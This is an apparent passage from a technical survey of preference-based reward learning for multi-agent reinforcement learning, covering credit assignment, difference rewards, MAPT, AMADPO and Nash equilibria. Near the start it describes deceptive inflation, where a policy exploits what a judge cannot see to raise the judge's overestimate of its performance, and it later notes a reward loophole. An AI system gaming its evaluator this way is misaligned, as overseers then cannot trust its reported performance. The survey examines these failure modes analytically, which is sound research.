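| | True average return | Return the judge expects |
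|---|---|---|
| Fast trip | $6 - 2 = 4$ | $6 - 0.4 = 5.6$ |
| Careful trip | $5$ | $5 - 0.4 = 4.6$ |

The judge prefers the fast trip 73% of the time, although the careful one is better by 1. The predictor's input includes every collision, but a fast trip with a collision gets the same labels as a fast trip without one, so it has no basis for penalising the collision. Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy raises the judge's overestimate of its performance like this, even if no agent intends it. They also describe overjustification, in which a policy performs worse to make a good impression. Robots that detour past the camera to show that they are undamaged would be an example.

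Removing the storeroom from the predictor's input would not stop the predictor from favouring fast trips, but it could prevent a different error. If the skilled teams in a small dataset happen to leave the storeroom in single file, a predictor with the storeroom in its input may learn to reward single file, which no judge saw or approved.

The obvious remedy is to show the judge the parts of the environment they cannot see, but this gives an already busy judge more to watch. Another is to include the judge's belief about those parts in the preference model. Lang and colleagues find that, if the designer knows this belief, the comparisons sometimes determine the return up to a constant. In other cases some ambiguity remains, and it can be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad policies. Experiments with scripted teachers provide little evidence about these problems, because a script that computes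 labels from the true reward has access to everything the reward depends on.

### Why team labels leave the credit open

Now suppose a centralised predictor has one output per agent, and the designer trains the sum on team labels. Let $r_1(s,\mathbf{a}), \dots, r_N(s,\mathbf{a})$ be any set of agent rewards that fits the labels. Choose any function $h(s,\mathbf{a})$ and set

$$r_1' = r_1 + h, \qquad r_2' = r_2 - h,$$

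leaving the other agents' rewards as they are. At every step $r_1' + r_2' = r_1 + r_2$, so the team reward is the same. Every segment therefore has the same total, every comparison has the same Bradley–Terry probability, and the loss is the same on any dataset. No number of team labels can favour one set of agent rewards over the other.

Kaufmann and colleagues call a reward function "partially identifiable" when another one would produce exactly the same feedback. If the judge sees everything, comparisons of all possible recordings determine the team's return up to a constant, a result that Lang and colleagues take from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues. However, these comparisons don't determine how to divide the return among the agents.

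Local predictors have little of this freedom, because each agent's predictor must be able to compute $h$ from that agent's own data. If the two agents' data have nothing in common and vary independently, $h$ can only be the constant that additive rewards leave arbitrary. If both agents see a coloured light, $h$ can depend on its colour. If both predictors read the global state and the joint action, $h$ can be any function of them.

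For the levers, take $h = -1$ for a match and $h = 0$ for a mismatch:

| Outcome | Team reward | Equal division (agent 1, agent 2) | Rival division (agent 1, agent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Mismatch | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the learning algorithm maximises the sum of the agents' rewards, as it does for Mu and colleagues, the two divisions are equivalent. If each agent maximises its own reward, they create different games. The equal division rewards both agents for matching. The rival division rewards agent 1 for mismatching and agent 2 for matching, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. The team then matches half the time, even though the predictor fits every team label as well as possible.

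Even when the algorithm maximises a sum, the problem can return if each agent's reward is first standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If matches make up half the data, then under the rival division a match becomes $-1$ for agent 1 and $+1$ for agent 2, and a mismatch becomes $+1$ and $-1$. The sum is always zero, so the team reward is lost. Zhang and colleagues standardise each agent's scores before adding them, which would be risky with predictors that take the joint action as input and train only on team labels.

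Gradient descent would rarely reach such an extreme division by itself. As with local predictors, outputs that start out similar tend to stay similar, so each ends up near $1/N$ of the team reward regardless of what the agents contributed.

Agent labels can show which division of the reward is correct. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes a separate label for each agent, which follows the Bradley–Terry model with that agent's own reward over the state and the joint action. Agent 1's label would favour a match 62% of the time under the equal division and 38% under the rival division, so agent labels for a few hundred comparisons would easily tell the two apart.

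The division matters in any system that uses the agent rewards separately. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a preference model that outputs global and local rewards, and uses them to give the centralised critic and the agents' policies different learning targets. The model uses value decomposition, which restricts how the rewards can be divided, so the proof above does not carry over directly.

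### One reward for everyone

Giving every agent the whole team reward avoids the conflict, because all agents then maximise the same reward. But each agent's reward also depends on the other agents' actions.

Suppose each of $N$ agents chooses a good or a bad action with equal probability, and each good action adds 1 to the team reward. An agent can estimate the value of its own good action by comparing the average reward when it chose well with the average when it chose badly. The true difference is 1. The other agents' choices add noise with variance $(N-1)/4$, so after $n$ rounds the estimate has a standard error of

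$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{n}}.$$

Reducing this noise to 0.25 takes 32 rounds for a team of three, 144 for a team of ten and 784 for a team of fifty. The predictor in this example is perfect, so better labels would not help. A centralised critic can remove some of the noise by estimating the value of the teammates' actions, but it must first learn to estimate that value.

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) describes the same weakness when a language model ranks joint actions. If one agent helps the team and another harms it, their contributions can cancel. With effects of $+1$ and $-1$, the team reward is zero, the same as if neither agent had done anything, so it neither encourages the helpful agent nor corrects the harmful one.

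### Difference rewards

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who studied how to reward members of large groups of learning agents, proposed a way to get an agent reward out of a team reward. Replace agent $i$'s action with a default $c_i$, keep everyone else's action, and subtract:

$$D_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = R(s,\mathbf{a}) - R(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $R$ is the team reward at one step and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' actions. The second term does not depend on agent $i$'s action, so changing that action changes $D_i$ by exactly as much as it changes $R$. An agent that improves its difference reward at a given step therefore also improves the team reward at that step.

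$D_i$ contains less noise from teammates, or none. In the example with $N$ agents, if the default is the bad action, $D_i$ is 1 for a good action and 0 for a bad one, whatever the others do. The choice of $h$ no longer matters, because $D_i$ uses only the team reward, which $h$ leaves unchanged. The predictor's arbitrary zero doesn't matter either, because a constant added to $R$ cancels.

For the levers, let the default be the right lever:

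| Joint action | Team reward | Agent 1's difference reward | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| left, right | 0 | $0 - 1 = -1$ | 0 |
| right, left | 0 | 0 | $0 - 1 = -1$ |
| right, right | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If agent 2 plays left, agent 1 gets 1 for left and 0 for right. If agent 2 plays right, agent 1 gets $-1$ for left and 0 for right. In both cases, agent 1 gains 1 by matching agent 2. But both agents receive 1 for left-left and 0 for right-right, although the two are equally good for the team. These values would swap if the default were left instead of right. A difference reward is thus a contribution relative to a default, and the difference rewards do not add up to the team reward. An algorithm that maximised their sum here would wrongly favour left-left over right-right.

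Difference rewards also don't solve the coordination problem. If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's left lever earns $+1$ half the time and $-1$ half the time, so its average is zero, the same as the right lever's.

A more serious objection to using a learned predictor is that the joint action with the default substituted in may be missing from its training data. Suppose every recorded team matches its levers. All comparisons are then ties, so a predictor that returns 1 for everything fits them perfectly and makes every difference reward zero. A predictor that returns 1 for a match and 1.4 for a mismatch fits just as well, but with right as the default it gives each agent $-0.4$ for left-left.

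Rare combinations cause a milder version of this. If each agent independently plays left 90% of the time, right-right makes up 1% of joint actions. A dataset of 500 one-step comparisons would contain about ten examples of it, and agent 1's difference reward at left-right depends on the value for right-right. "Do nothing" can be a particularly bad default, though a natural one, because a robot that does nothing in the middle of a joint lift drops the load, and recordings of competent teams won't often show that.

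Unilateral data help here because they contain the joint actions that the subtraction uses. At left-left, agent 1's difference reward requires the value of right-left, where only agent 1's action has changed. A designer could also choose defaults from the actions the agent often takes in similar states.

Even with perfect data, the formula replaces an action at only one step, so it misses later consequences, such as a signal helping a teammate avoid a collision ten steps later. Including them would require subtracting expected future rewards instead of immediate ones, which requires a simulator or a reliable critic.

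### The Multi-Agent Preference Transformer

The Multi-Agent Preference Transformer, or MAPT, is the system of Zhu and colleagues. It addresses two weaknesses of earlier predictors: they cannot express intricate interactions among agents, and they tend to spread reward uniformly. Kou and colleagues write the total score that it and three other predictors give a segment in a common form:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\mathrm{AGG}\big(\rho(o_{t,1}, a_{t,1}), \dots, \rho(o_{t,N}, a_{t,N})\big).$$

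The function $\rho$ processes one agent's observation and action at step $t$, AGG combines the results for all agents, and $w_t$ is the step's weight. The totals enter the Bradley–Terry formula as usual. The other three predictors use an average for AGG, while MAPT uses a transformer. MAPT is therefore centralised in that it takes all agents' observations and actions as input, but in this form it has no separate access to information that no agent observes.

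A transformer processes a list of tokens, which here stand for agents or time steps. It computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from each token. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, turns the products into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. If a robot's query gives a product of 2 with a nearby teammate's key and 0 with a distant teammate's key, the weights for those two teammates are in the ratio 0.88 to 0.12. Further layers then process this sum.

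MAPT can represent interactions between agents because it mixes their tokens before computing the final score. In the lever example, suppose each agent's token carries $x = 1$ for left or $-1$ for right, and attention gives both tokens equal weight. The mixture is $1$ or $-1$ when the agents match and $0$ when they don't. A later layer that takes the absolute value then returns exactly the team reward.

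Zhu and colleagues call the architecture cascading because it uses transformers in sequence to handle dependencies among agents and over time. For the time dimension, MAPT builds on the Preference Transformer, a single-agent design from 2023. That model processes the steps in order, so its reward at one step can depend on earlier steps but not later ones. A final attention layer gives each step an importance weight, and the weighted rewards add up to the segment's score.

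The weights change how a label affects the predictor. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the third step's reward receives eight times as much gradient as the first, whereas without weights the two would receive the same amount. If a crash at the third step decided the comparison, most of the correction should go to that step's reward.

But the label doesn't indicate that the crash decided the comparison. A step with weight 0.8 and reward 1 adds as much to the total as one with weight 0.4 and reward 2. The network has to learn useful weights from patterns across many comparisons, such as clips with crashes losing to otherwise similar clips without them. Zhang and colleagues instead add a squared-error penalty that makes rewards more uniform over time. This penalty should suit tasks where reward depends on slowly changing distances, while MAPT's weights should suit tasks where a few moments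 matter. Comparisons of whole clips may be consistent with either assumption about how reward is spread over time.

More information about the steps would help more than a different architecture. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gets this information from expert demonstrations. It weights each step of a compared recording by how closely the step resembles the demonstrations, and uses these weights in the Bradley–Terry model. The weights therefore come from outside the labels, but a designer has to obtain the demonstrations.

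Learned step weights also complicate the choice of reward for training the policies. Only the weighted sum is checked against the labels, so policies trained on the unweighted rewards maximise an untested quantity. If the policies train on the weighted rewards instead, each step's reward depends on which other steps are in the same clip.

### Policies trained on MAPT's rewards

Zhu and colleagues report substantial improvements on cooperative tasks and a learned reward that closely resembles the expert-defined one, but later results are less favourable.

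*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the single-agent Preference Transformer with a plain network that scores each step individually. On simulated robot tasks, policies trained on the transformer's rewards did worse. A likely cause, according to the paper, is that transformers have trouble with inputs longer than those they were trained on. It gives the example of a 712-step episode, which is far longer than the segments judges usually compare. MAPT inherits the transformer design that had this problem, but the experiment did not include teams.

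Kou and colleagues tested MAPT on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which each agent controls one unit. They used twelve maps with two datasets each. Teams in every dataset deliberately mixed agents of different skill, with medium and poor policies in the "low" version and good and poor policies in the "medium" version. A scripted teacher labelled 500 pairs of segments per dataset. They then used the same offline learning algorithm, ICQ, to train policies on the rewards from each predictor.

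These are the averages over all 24 datasets, calculated from their table of episode returns:

| Source of the reward | Average return |
|---|---|
| True reward | 8.9 |
| Preference Transformer, averaging over agents | 5.5 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM), averaging over agents | 4.9 |
| MAPT | 4.6 |
| Plain network, averaging over agents | 1.4 |
| No reward; policies imitate the recordings | 5.3 |

MAPT had the best score of the four predictors on eight datasets, and the Preference Transformer on ten. On two datasets all four scored the same. With ten marines against eleven, MAPT scored 9.7 and 10.1, higher than the true reward (8.9 and 9.0). With a mixed team of two Stalkers and three Zealots, it scored about 0.5 on both datasets, while the Preference Transformer scored 6.9 and 12.5.

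Leaving out ties, the table shows that MAPT beat the Preference Transformer on six of eight datasets with only marines and lost on six of eight with several unit types. This suggests that modelling interactions helps less in mixed teams, where one might expect it to help most. I would not read much into this pattern, because the maps differ in many other ways. The table also lists identical imitation scores, with identical spreads, for two different maps, so I am wary of individual entries.

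The comparison does not isolate learning from team labels, because Kou and colleagues also gave all four predictors agent labels to make the comparison with their own method fair. Those labels supply some of the credit information that MAPT was supposed to extract from team labels, and they may have helped the simpler predictors more than MAPT. Offline learning adds further noise, as shown by the cases where a learned reward beat the true one.

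Still, a policy that only imitated the recordings did better than one trained on MAPT's rewards on 14 of the 24 datasets. Kou and colleagues attribute such failures partly to training the reward and the policy separately, and they show a map on which MAPT's rewards do not match the true ones. Their own method nevertheless uses MAPT to predict which segment is better and to weight the agents, but not to supply rewards. The method scored higher than ICQ with MAPT's rewards on 21 of the 24 datasets. It also updates the policies differently, so the gain may come as much from the new training procedure as from the new use of MAPT.

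## Adding preference labels for each agent

A team label applies one verdict to every agent in a segment, including agents that did the opposite of what the verdict suggests. Kou and colleagues illustrate this with the StarCraft map 2s3z, where the team has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. In their recordings, either a "medium" or a "poor" policy controls each unit. One possible pair of segments is:

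| Unit | Policy in segment 0 | Policy in segment 1 | Better segment for this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalker 1 | medium | poor | 0 |
| Stalker 2 | poor | medium | 1 |
| Zealot 1 | medium | poor | 0 |
| Zealot 2 | medium | poor | 0 |
| Zealot 3 | poor | medium | 1 |

The team label marks segment 0 as preferred. An algorithm that moves every agent towards the preferred segment would teach Stalker 2 and Zealot 3 to copy their worse performance.

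Such conflicts become more common as teams grow. Suppose each agent plays well in half of all segments, independently of the others, and the team label goes to the segment in which more agents play well. If an agent plays well in only one of two segments, the team label goes to the other segment 18.5% of the time in a team of five, 29% in a team of ten and 41% in a team of fifty, excluding ties.

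With enough varied comparisons, an additive predictor can still identify which agents played well. Agent labels provide this information directly, but someone has to judge each agent.

### What each kind of comparison determines

A judge can compare different agents within one segment, or the same agent in two segments. The Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into different facts about the rewards. Write $R_i(\sigma)$ for agent $i$'s total reward in segment $\sigma$:

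| Comparison | What it determines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The team in two segments | $\sum_i R_i(\sigma^1) - \sum_i R_i(\sigma^0)$ | how the total divides among the agents |
| Agents $i$ and $j$ in one segment | $R_i(\sigma) - R_j(\sigma)$ | any amount added to every agent in that segment |
| Agent $i$ in two segments | $R_i(\sigma^1) - R_i(\sigma^0)$ | one constant per agent |

*Dual Preferences-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (DPM; Kang, Lee and Yun, 2024) combines team comparisons with comparisons between agents. In this method, GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every time step. Kang and colleagues report significant improvements over their baselines in StarCraft battles with sparse rewards.

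In principle, using both kinds of label determines how to divide credit between the agents, which team labels alone leave undetermined. In the earlier example, skill adds 3 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, but team labels may reveal only the sum of 4. If unskilled play is worth nothing, comparing the two agents when both are skilled shows that agent 1 contributes 2 more than agent 2, so their contributions must be 3 and 1.

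However, this calculation assumes that the judge is equally consistent in both tasks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the more reliably the judge prefers one side, the larger the inferred difference. If the judge is more consistent when comparing agents, so that the log-odds are twice as large, the estimated difference is 4 instead of 2, and the estimated contributions are 4 and 0. If a language model returns the same ranking every time, its labels show the order of the agents but not the size of the gaps.

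Kim and colleagues, who work with unmanned boats, compare boats within an episode. The judge marks each boat as good or poor, and the loss compares every good boat with every poor one, so three good boats and two poor ones yield six comparisons from five marks. With these labels, the reward model predicted preferences about dangerous crossings with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 80.6% with team labels. For preferences about how attackers were divided among defenders, accuracy was 94.7% with agent labels and 84.0% with team labels. Agent labels seem to make interactions easier to learn, although finding the boat at fault in one episode may also be easier than choosing the better of two episodes.

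If all five boats cross each other dangerously, the episode has no good boat to compare with a poor one, so it contributes nothing to training. Adding 10 to every boat's reward in that episode would not change any comparison. The network may still score the boats low because it has learned from other episodes what a dangerous crossing looks like, but the labels do not ensure this. Kim and colleagues train the policies on the learned reward plus the task's original reward, but the original reward has no term for dangerous crossings, so it cannot supply the missing penalty.

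### How AMADPO uses agent labels

Kou and colleagues' method, AMADPO (Agent-aware Multi-Agent Direct Preference Optimization), combines team labels with comparisons of the same agent in two segments. It trains policies directly on preferences, without a reward.

First, it trains a predictor that gives each observation and action a preference score. An agent's scores, weighted and summed over the steps, enter the Bradley–Terry formula to predict that agent's label. The scores of all agents together predict the team label. The loss has a global part for the team labels and a local part for the agent labels:

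$$L = L_{\text{global}} + \lambda_l L_{\text{local}}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda_l \le 1.$$

The choice of $\lambda_l$ matters most when the labels conflict, as they do for Stalker 2. Suppose the predictor averages the five agents' scores and every predicted probability is 50%, as at the start of training. The team label pushes Stalker 2's score in segment 0 up with a gradient of size $0.5/5 = 0.1$, and its agent label pushes the same score down with a gradient of size $0.5\lambda_l$. The agent label outweighs the team label only if $\lambda_l$ exceeds 0.2, or $1/N$ for a team of $N$.

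The trained predictor then supplies team labels for new pairs of segments that no judge has seen. It also supplies a weight for each agent in each segment. If $\rho_i$ is agent $i$'s score for the whole segment, its weight in the preferred segment is

$$\omega_i^+ = \frac{e^{\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\rho_j/\tau}}.$$

This function, the softmax, turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest-scoring agents. Suppose the predictor gives each medium unit a score of 1 and each poor unit a score of 0, and $\tau = 1$. In segment 0, the three medium units get weights of about 0.27 each, and the two poor units get about 0.10 each.

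In the rejected segment, training moves the policies away from the recorded behaviour, so a large weight on a good agent would be harmful. AMADPO therefore reverses the sign of the scores there:

$$\omega_i^- = \frac{e^{-\rho_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-\rho_j/\tau}}.$$

In segment 1, each of the three poor units now gets 0.27 and each of the two medium units gets 0.10. Without the reversal, each medium unit would get 0.32.

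The last step trains the policies. For each agent, AMADPO measures how far the policy $\pi_i$ is from the agent's recorded actions over $T$ steps:

$$d(\pi_i, \sigma_i) = -\frac{\alpha}{T} \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_i(a_{t,i} \mid o_{t,i})}{\mu_i(a_{t,i} \mid o_{t,i})}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ is a policy that imitates the recordings, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The distance falls when $\pi_i$ makes the recorded actions more likely than $\mu_i$ does. Let $D^+$ and $D^-$ be the weighted sums of the agents' distances in the preferred and rejected segments. The loss is

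$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\log \frac{e^{-D^+}}{e^{-D^+} + \lambda_p e^{-D^-}}.$$

When $\lambda_p = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry loss with $-D$ in place of the summed reward. A smaller $\lambda_p$ reduces the influence of the rejected segment.

AMADPO's weights are all positive, so Stalker 2's policy still moves towards its poor play in segment 0 and away from its medium play in segment 1. This is weaker than learning from good agents in both segments, which is how Kou and colleagues describe AMADPO. The method only makes Stalker 2's step smaller, with a weight of 0.10 instead of the 0.20 it would have if all weights were equal. Stalker 1's policy moves in the right direction with a weight of 0.27. Over many pairs, the helpful steps should therefore outweigh the harmful ones by more than they would with equal weights.

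A designer could instead use each agent's own label to choose which segment its policy moves towards. That would correct the direction for Stalker 2, but its policy would learn nothing from the team label about whether its behaviour suited its teammates.

### AMADPO's results in StarCraft

Kou and colleagues tested AMADPO on the same 24 datasets as MAPT, each with 500 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. They trained every method with five random seeds and tested it over 32 episodes. AMADPO's return averaged 9.6 over the datasets in their results table. The offline learner ICQ averaged 8.9 with the true team reward. CPL and DPPO, two direct preference methods that Kou and colleagues adapted from single agents to teams, averaged 7.1 and 6.1.

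AMADPO had the highest score on 15 of the 24 datasets and beat ICQ with the true reward on 19. These results, all from the better-quality datasets, show how much the comparison varies by map:

| Map | AMADPO | ICQ, true reward | ICQ, MAPT's reward | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight marines against eight | 15.0 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Corridor | 13.7 | 10.4 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
| Three marines against three | 8.6 | 7.7 | 11.1 | 6.7 |
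| Ten marines against eleven | 9.1 | 9.0 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| One Colossus, three Stalkers, five Zealots | 12.6 | 17.7 | 8.1 | 12.7 |
| Six Hydralisks against eight Zealots | 9.3 | 11.3 | 1.3 | 8.7 |

Preferences could beat the true reward because the agent labels show which units had the better policies, which the team reward does not. This extra information also complicates the comparison with CPL and DPPO, which have no agent weights. Kou and colleagues add that most direct methods cannot use unlabelled pairs, so AMADPO may have trained on several times as much data.

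Comparing AMADPO with a version that weights all agents equally would be a cleaner test. The temperature experiments come closest to this comparison, because a higher $\tau$ makes the weights more equal. Raising $\tau$ from 0.5 to 2 improved the return from 5.4 to 8.6 with eight marines against nine and the lower-quality data, but lowered it by at most 1 on three other datasets.

Reversing the weights in the rejected segment appears to help more. It raised the return by 1.9 to 3.4 on the four datasets Kou and colleagues tested. However, another table in the paper lists the four scores without the reversal, with two of them swapped, as results for a different distance measure. One of the two sets is probably a copying error, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

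### How many labels each method needs

By Kou and colleagues' count, DPM needs

$$2T \times \frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

agent labels for each pair of segments of length $T$, because it compares every pair of agents at every step of both segments. AMADPO needs $N$, one for each agent. With 50 steps and ten agents, that is 4,500 against 10. For 500 pairs of segments, it is 2.25 million against 5,000.

This overstates the work that DPM requires. A ranking of ten agents implies 45 comparisons, but producing it doesn't take 45 separate judgements. A language model can return the whole ranking in one answer, so each pair of segments needs 100 answers. A person who compares agents two at a time can sort ten of them with 22 well-chosen comparisons, or 2,200 per pair of segments.

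DPM's labels also contain information that AMADPO's lack. If a unit plays well except for one disastrous retreat, a ranking at each step can show when the retreat happened. With a single label for the unit's whole segment, the predictor has to learn the timing from other segments. Kou and colleagues did not include DPM in their experiments, so their results don't show which method makes better use of a fixed labelling budget.

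### Can a judge assess one agent alone?

AMADPO compares an agent's behaviour in two segments, but the agent's teammates may have behaved differently in each. Suppose agent 1 in the lever game plays left in both segments, and agent 2 matches it in only one. Someone judging agent 1 by results would prefer the segment where the levers matched, while someone judging it by its actions would call it a tie. AMADPO's formula for the agent label uses only that agent's observations and actions, so it must predict a tie when these are the same in both segments.

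Kou and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by generating the labels with a script. They trained whole teams with two standard algorithms, saved the policies at regular intervals and sorted them by team return into poor, medium and good pools. They then assembled new teams from individual policies in different pools. The script derives the team label from the true reward, and each agent's label from the pool its policy came from. An agent therefore counts as good if the team it trained with did well.

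Agent labels can be misleading when the agents depend on a shared convention. Suppose one trained two-agent team always plays left and another always plays right. Both teams earn 1, so all four policies go into the good pool. A new team with one agent from each earns 0, but replacing its second agent with a poor policy that plays at random raises the average to 0.5. The agent label still favours the good policy, even though the team earns more with the poor one. The team label is therefore the better guide here, unlike in the 2s3z example.

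Scripted labels based on which policy produced each recording also don't reflect what happened in the segment. A medium policy may blunder in a short segment and still get the better label, whereas a person would take the blunder into account.

One way to isolate an agent's contribution is to keep its teammates' policies the same in both segments. Apart from chance, any difference in the team's result then comes from that agent, so a team label also shows which of the agent's behaviours was better. Agent labels are most useful when such recordings are not available, but the judge then has to imagine how the team would have done if the agent had acted differently, which is the comparison behind difference rewards. This may be harder for a person watching a crowded battle than deciding which team did better.

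### Feedback in words

*M³HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets people tell agents what to do instead of comparing recordings. In its version of Overcooked, three agents make a salad and receive a reward of 200 for delivering the right one, or a penalty of 50 for delivering the wrong food. Training pauses every 5,000 episodes, up to five times, so that a person can watch recordings and comment on them in ordinary language.

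GPT-4o assigns each comment to a particular agent or to all of them, then chooses a reward template and fills in the details. One person said that the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion. The language model turned this into a reward for the red chef alone:

$$r_{\text{red}} = -\lVert \text{position of red chef} - \text{position of onion} \rVert.$$

Other templates reward particular actions or changes in the kitchen, so a single comment identifies both the agent and the desired change, whereas a predictor might need many comparisons to learn either. The formula is also easy to check for loopholes. For example, if the onion's recorded position moves with the chef who carries it, the red chef gets the highest possible reward from this term by never putting the onion down.

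M³HF limits the effect of unhelpful feedback by combining all the reward terms in a weighted sum and reducing the weights of older ones. After each round of training, it raises the newest term's weight if performance on the original task has improved and lowers it otherwise. Wang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, unhelpful feedback can cause only a limited loss, however many rounds there are.

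The protection depends on having a task reward to check against, so M³HF is better suited to tasks whose reward is known but hard to learn from than to goals that nobody has been able to write down. If someone asks the chefs to stay out of each other's way and this slows deliveries, the system will reduce the weight of that request even though the person meant it.

In one divided kitchen with a three-ingredient salad, the full method achieved an average return of 102.7. The return was 68.7 without weight adjustment, 45.3 when the language model did not first sort the comments by agent and fit them to templates, and 43.1 when a person gave feedback only once, at the start. Repeated observation seems to matter, because a person who has seen the agents crowd around the same object can correct that specific mistake.

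Wang and colleagues also compared M³HF with three rewards they wrote by hand before training. After 1,000 iterations, these gave returns of 94.9, 34.5 and 33.8. The best of them rewarded an agent for picking up or chopping any ingredient. M³HF reached 164.8 after 400 iterations, a large advantage even though each result comes from only three random seeds. The experiments don't show how much of this advantage came from directing comments to individual agents. Testing that would require giving the same new reward terms to every agent.

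The quality of the comments made a large difference. When the feedback falsely claimed that the agents had completed the task and had nothing to improve, their performance stayed slightly below that of the same learning algorithm without feedback. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the person with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could watch the recordings. It gave vague advice such as "improve coordination", which was hard to turn into a reward and brought little benefit. That model dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about what newer ones could do.

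### Language models as judges of credit

*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* also gives each agent its own reward, but the language model ranks actions instead of interpreting a person's comments. The method extracts the team's objective and the main steps towards it from an existing team reward and includes them in the prompt. The language model then ranks each agent's actions by how much they help the team. From these rankings, the method learns a function $\Phi_i$ that estimates how promising a state is for agent $i$, and rewards the agent for improving it:

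$$F_i = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s).$$

This form, a potential-based reward, prevents an agent from accumulating reward by moving back and forth. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi_i$ is minus the distance to an onion, an agent earns 2 by moving from five steps away to three, and loses 2 by moving back. A reward of minus the distance at every step, like the one for the red chef, would keep favouring an agent that stayed near the onion.

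It also makes ranking errors less harmful. Over an episode, the rewards add up to the change in $\Phi_i$ from start to finish, so an agent can't accumulate reward by repeatedly returning to a state whose value is too high. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* reports that the method tolerates ranking errors, and that its agents learned faster and achieved higher returns than agents with handwritten individual rewards.

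Asking the language model several times can reduce random errors. If it ranks two actions correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is correct 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the error comes from the prompt. For example, if the prompt's description of the battle omits a unit's remaining health, the model may label charging as the better action for a nearly dead unit in all five answers.

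Language models can also help with credit assignment without judging agents separately. *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares whole trajectories, either by their total rewards or with a language model that also considers success rates and other features of the play. The learning algorithm then divides the credit among agents. The preferences still start from a reward that the environment supplies, as do the rankings in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, so neither method shows how well a language model would assign credit from only a person's description of good teamwork.

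## Separate rewards for agents with different interests

In the examples so far, a team mostly had one goal, and agent rewards were a way of dividing it up. Agents can also want different things, or serve people who do. Suppose delivery robots from two companies meet at a corridor that is wide enough for only one of them. Each robot can go or wait:

| Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Reward for robot 1 | Reward for robot 2 |
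|---|---|---|---|
| goes | waits | 3 | 1 |
| waits | goes | 1 | 3 |
| goes | goes | −4 | −4 |
| waits | waits | 0 | 0 |

A designer who divides a team reward can use any division that makes the agents behave well. Here, each agent's reward describes what its company wants. A predictor that gives both robots 2 whenever one goes and the other waits gets the total right but both individual rewards wrong.

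Team labels can't correct this error. A judge who cares equally about both companies has no preference, because the total reward is 4 whichever robot goes first. If the companies judge for themselves, company 1 prefers the clip where its own robot goes first 88% of the time, and company 2 prefers the other clip just as often. Learning such rewards therefore requires per-agent labels as well as per-agent rewards.

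Each agent's reward may still depend on the global state and the joint action. Going is worth 3 to robot 1 if robot 2 waits and −4 if it doesn't, while a local predictor has to give one number for both cases. In fact, if every agent's reward depended only on its own action, each agent in a one-step game would have an action that was best whatever the others did. The corridor would then pose no problem. (Over several steps, agents can also get in each other's way by changing the state.)

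### Nash equilibrium and the Nash gap

When rewards conflict, there is usually no joint policy that is best for everyone. Zhang and colleagues look instead for a Nash equilibrium, which no agent can improve on by changing its own policy alone. Write $V_i(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward under the joint policy $\pi$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of the other agents. Then $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

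$$V_i(\pi^*) \ge V_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i})$$

for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i$. The Nash gap adds up what each agent could gain by changing alone:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \left[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi)\right].$$

In the corridor, the gap is zero when one robot goes and the other waits. If both wait, each could gain 3 by going, so the gap is 6. If both go, each could gain 5 by waiting, so the gap is 10.

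A gap of zero doesn't guarantee a good outcome. The corridor has another equilibrium, in which each robot goes with probability 3/8. Going and waiting then both earn 3/8 on average, so neither robot can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Yet both companies would be better off if either robot always went first.

Nash equilibria don't change if a constant is added to one agent's rewards or if those rewards are multiplied by a positive number. The constant cancels because the equilibrium condition compares two values for the same agent. This property suits learned rewards, because agent labels leave an arbitrary constant in each agent's reward and the reward's scale depends on how consistent the judge is.

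Suppose company 1's judge is consistent enough to double the log-odds, so that the company's learned rewards double. The equilibria stay the same, but a designer who adds the two companies' rewards now gets $6 + 1 = 7$ when robot 1 goes first and $2 + 3 = 5$ when robot 2 does. The designer would therefore send robot 1 first because its company's judge is more consistent.

### A preference model for each agent

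In Zhang and colleagues' theory, each comparison of two recordings $\tau$ and $\tau'$ has one label per agent. Each label follows the Bradley–Terry model, with that agent's own reward in place of the team's. The rewards are linear, $r_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = \theta_i^\top \phi(s,\mathbf{a})$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta_i$ contains the weights to learn. Each agent's weights are fitted by logistic regression.

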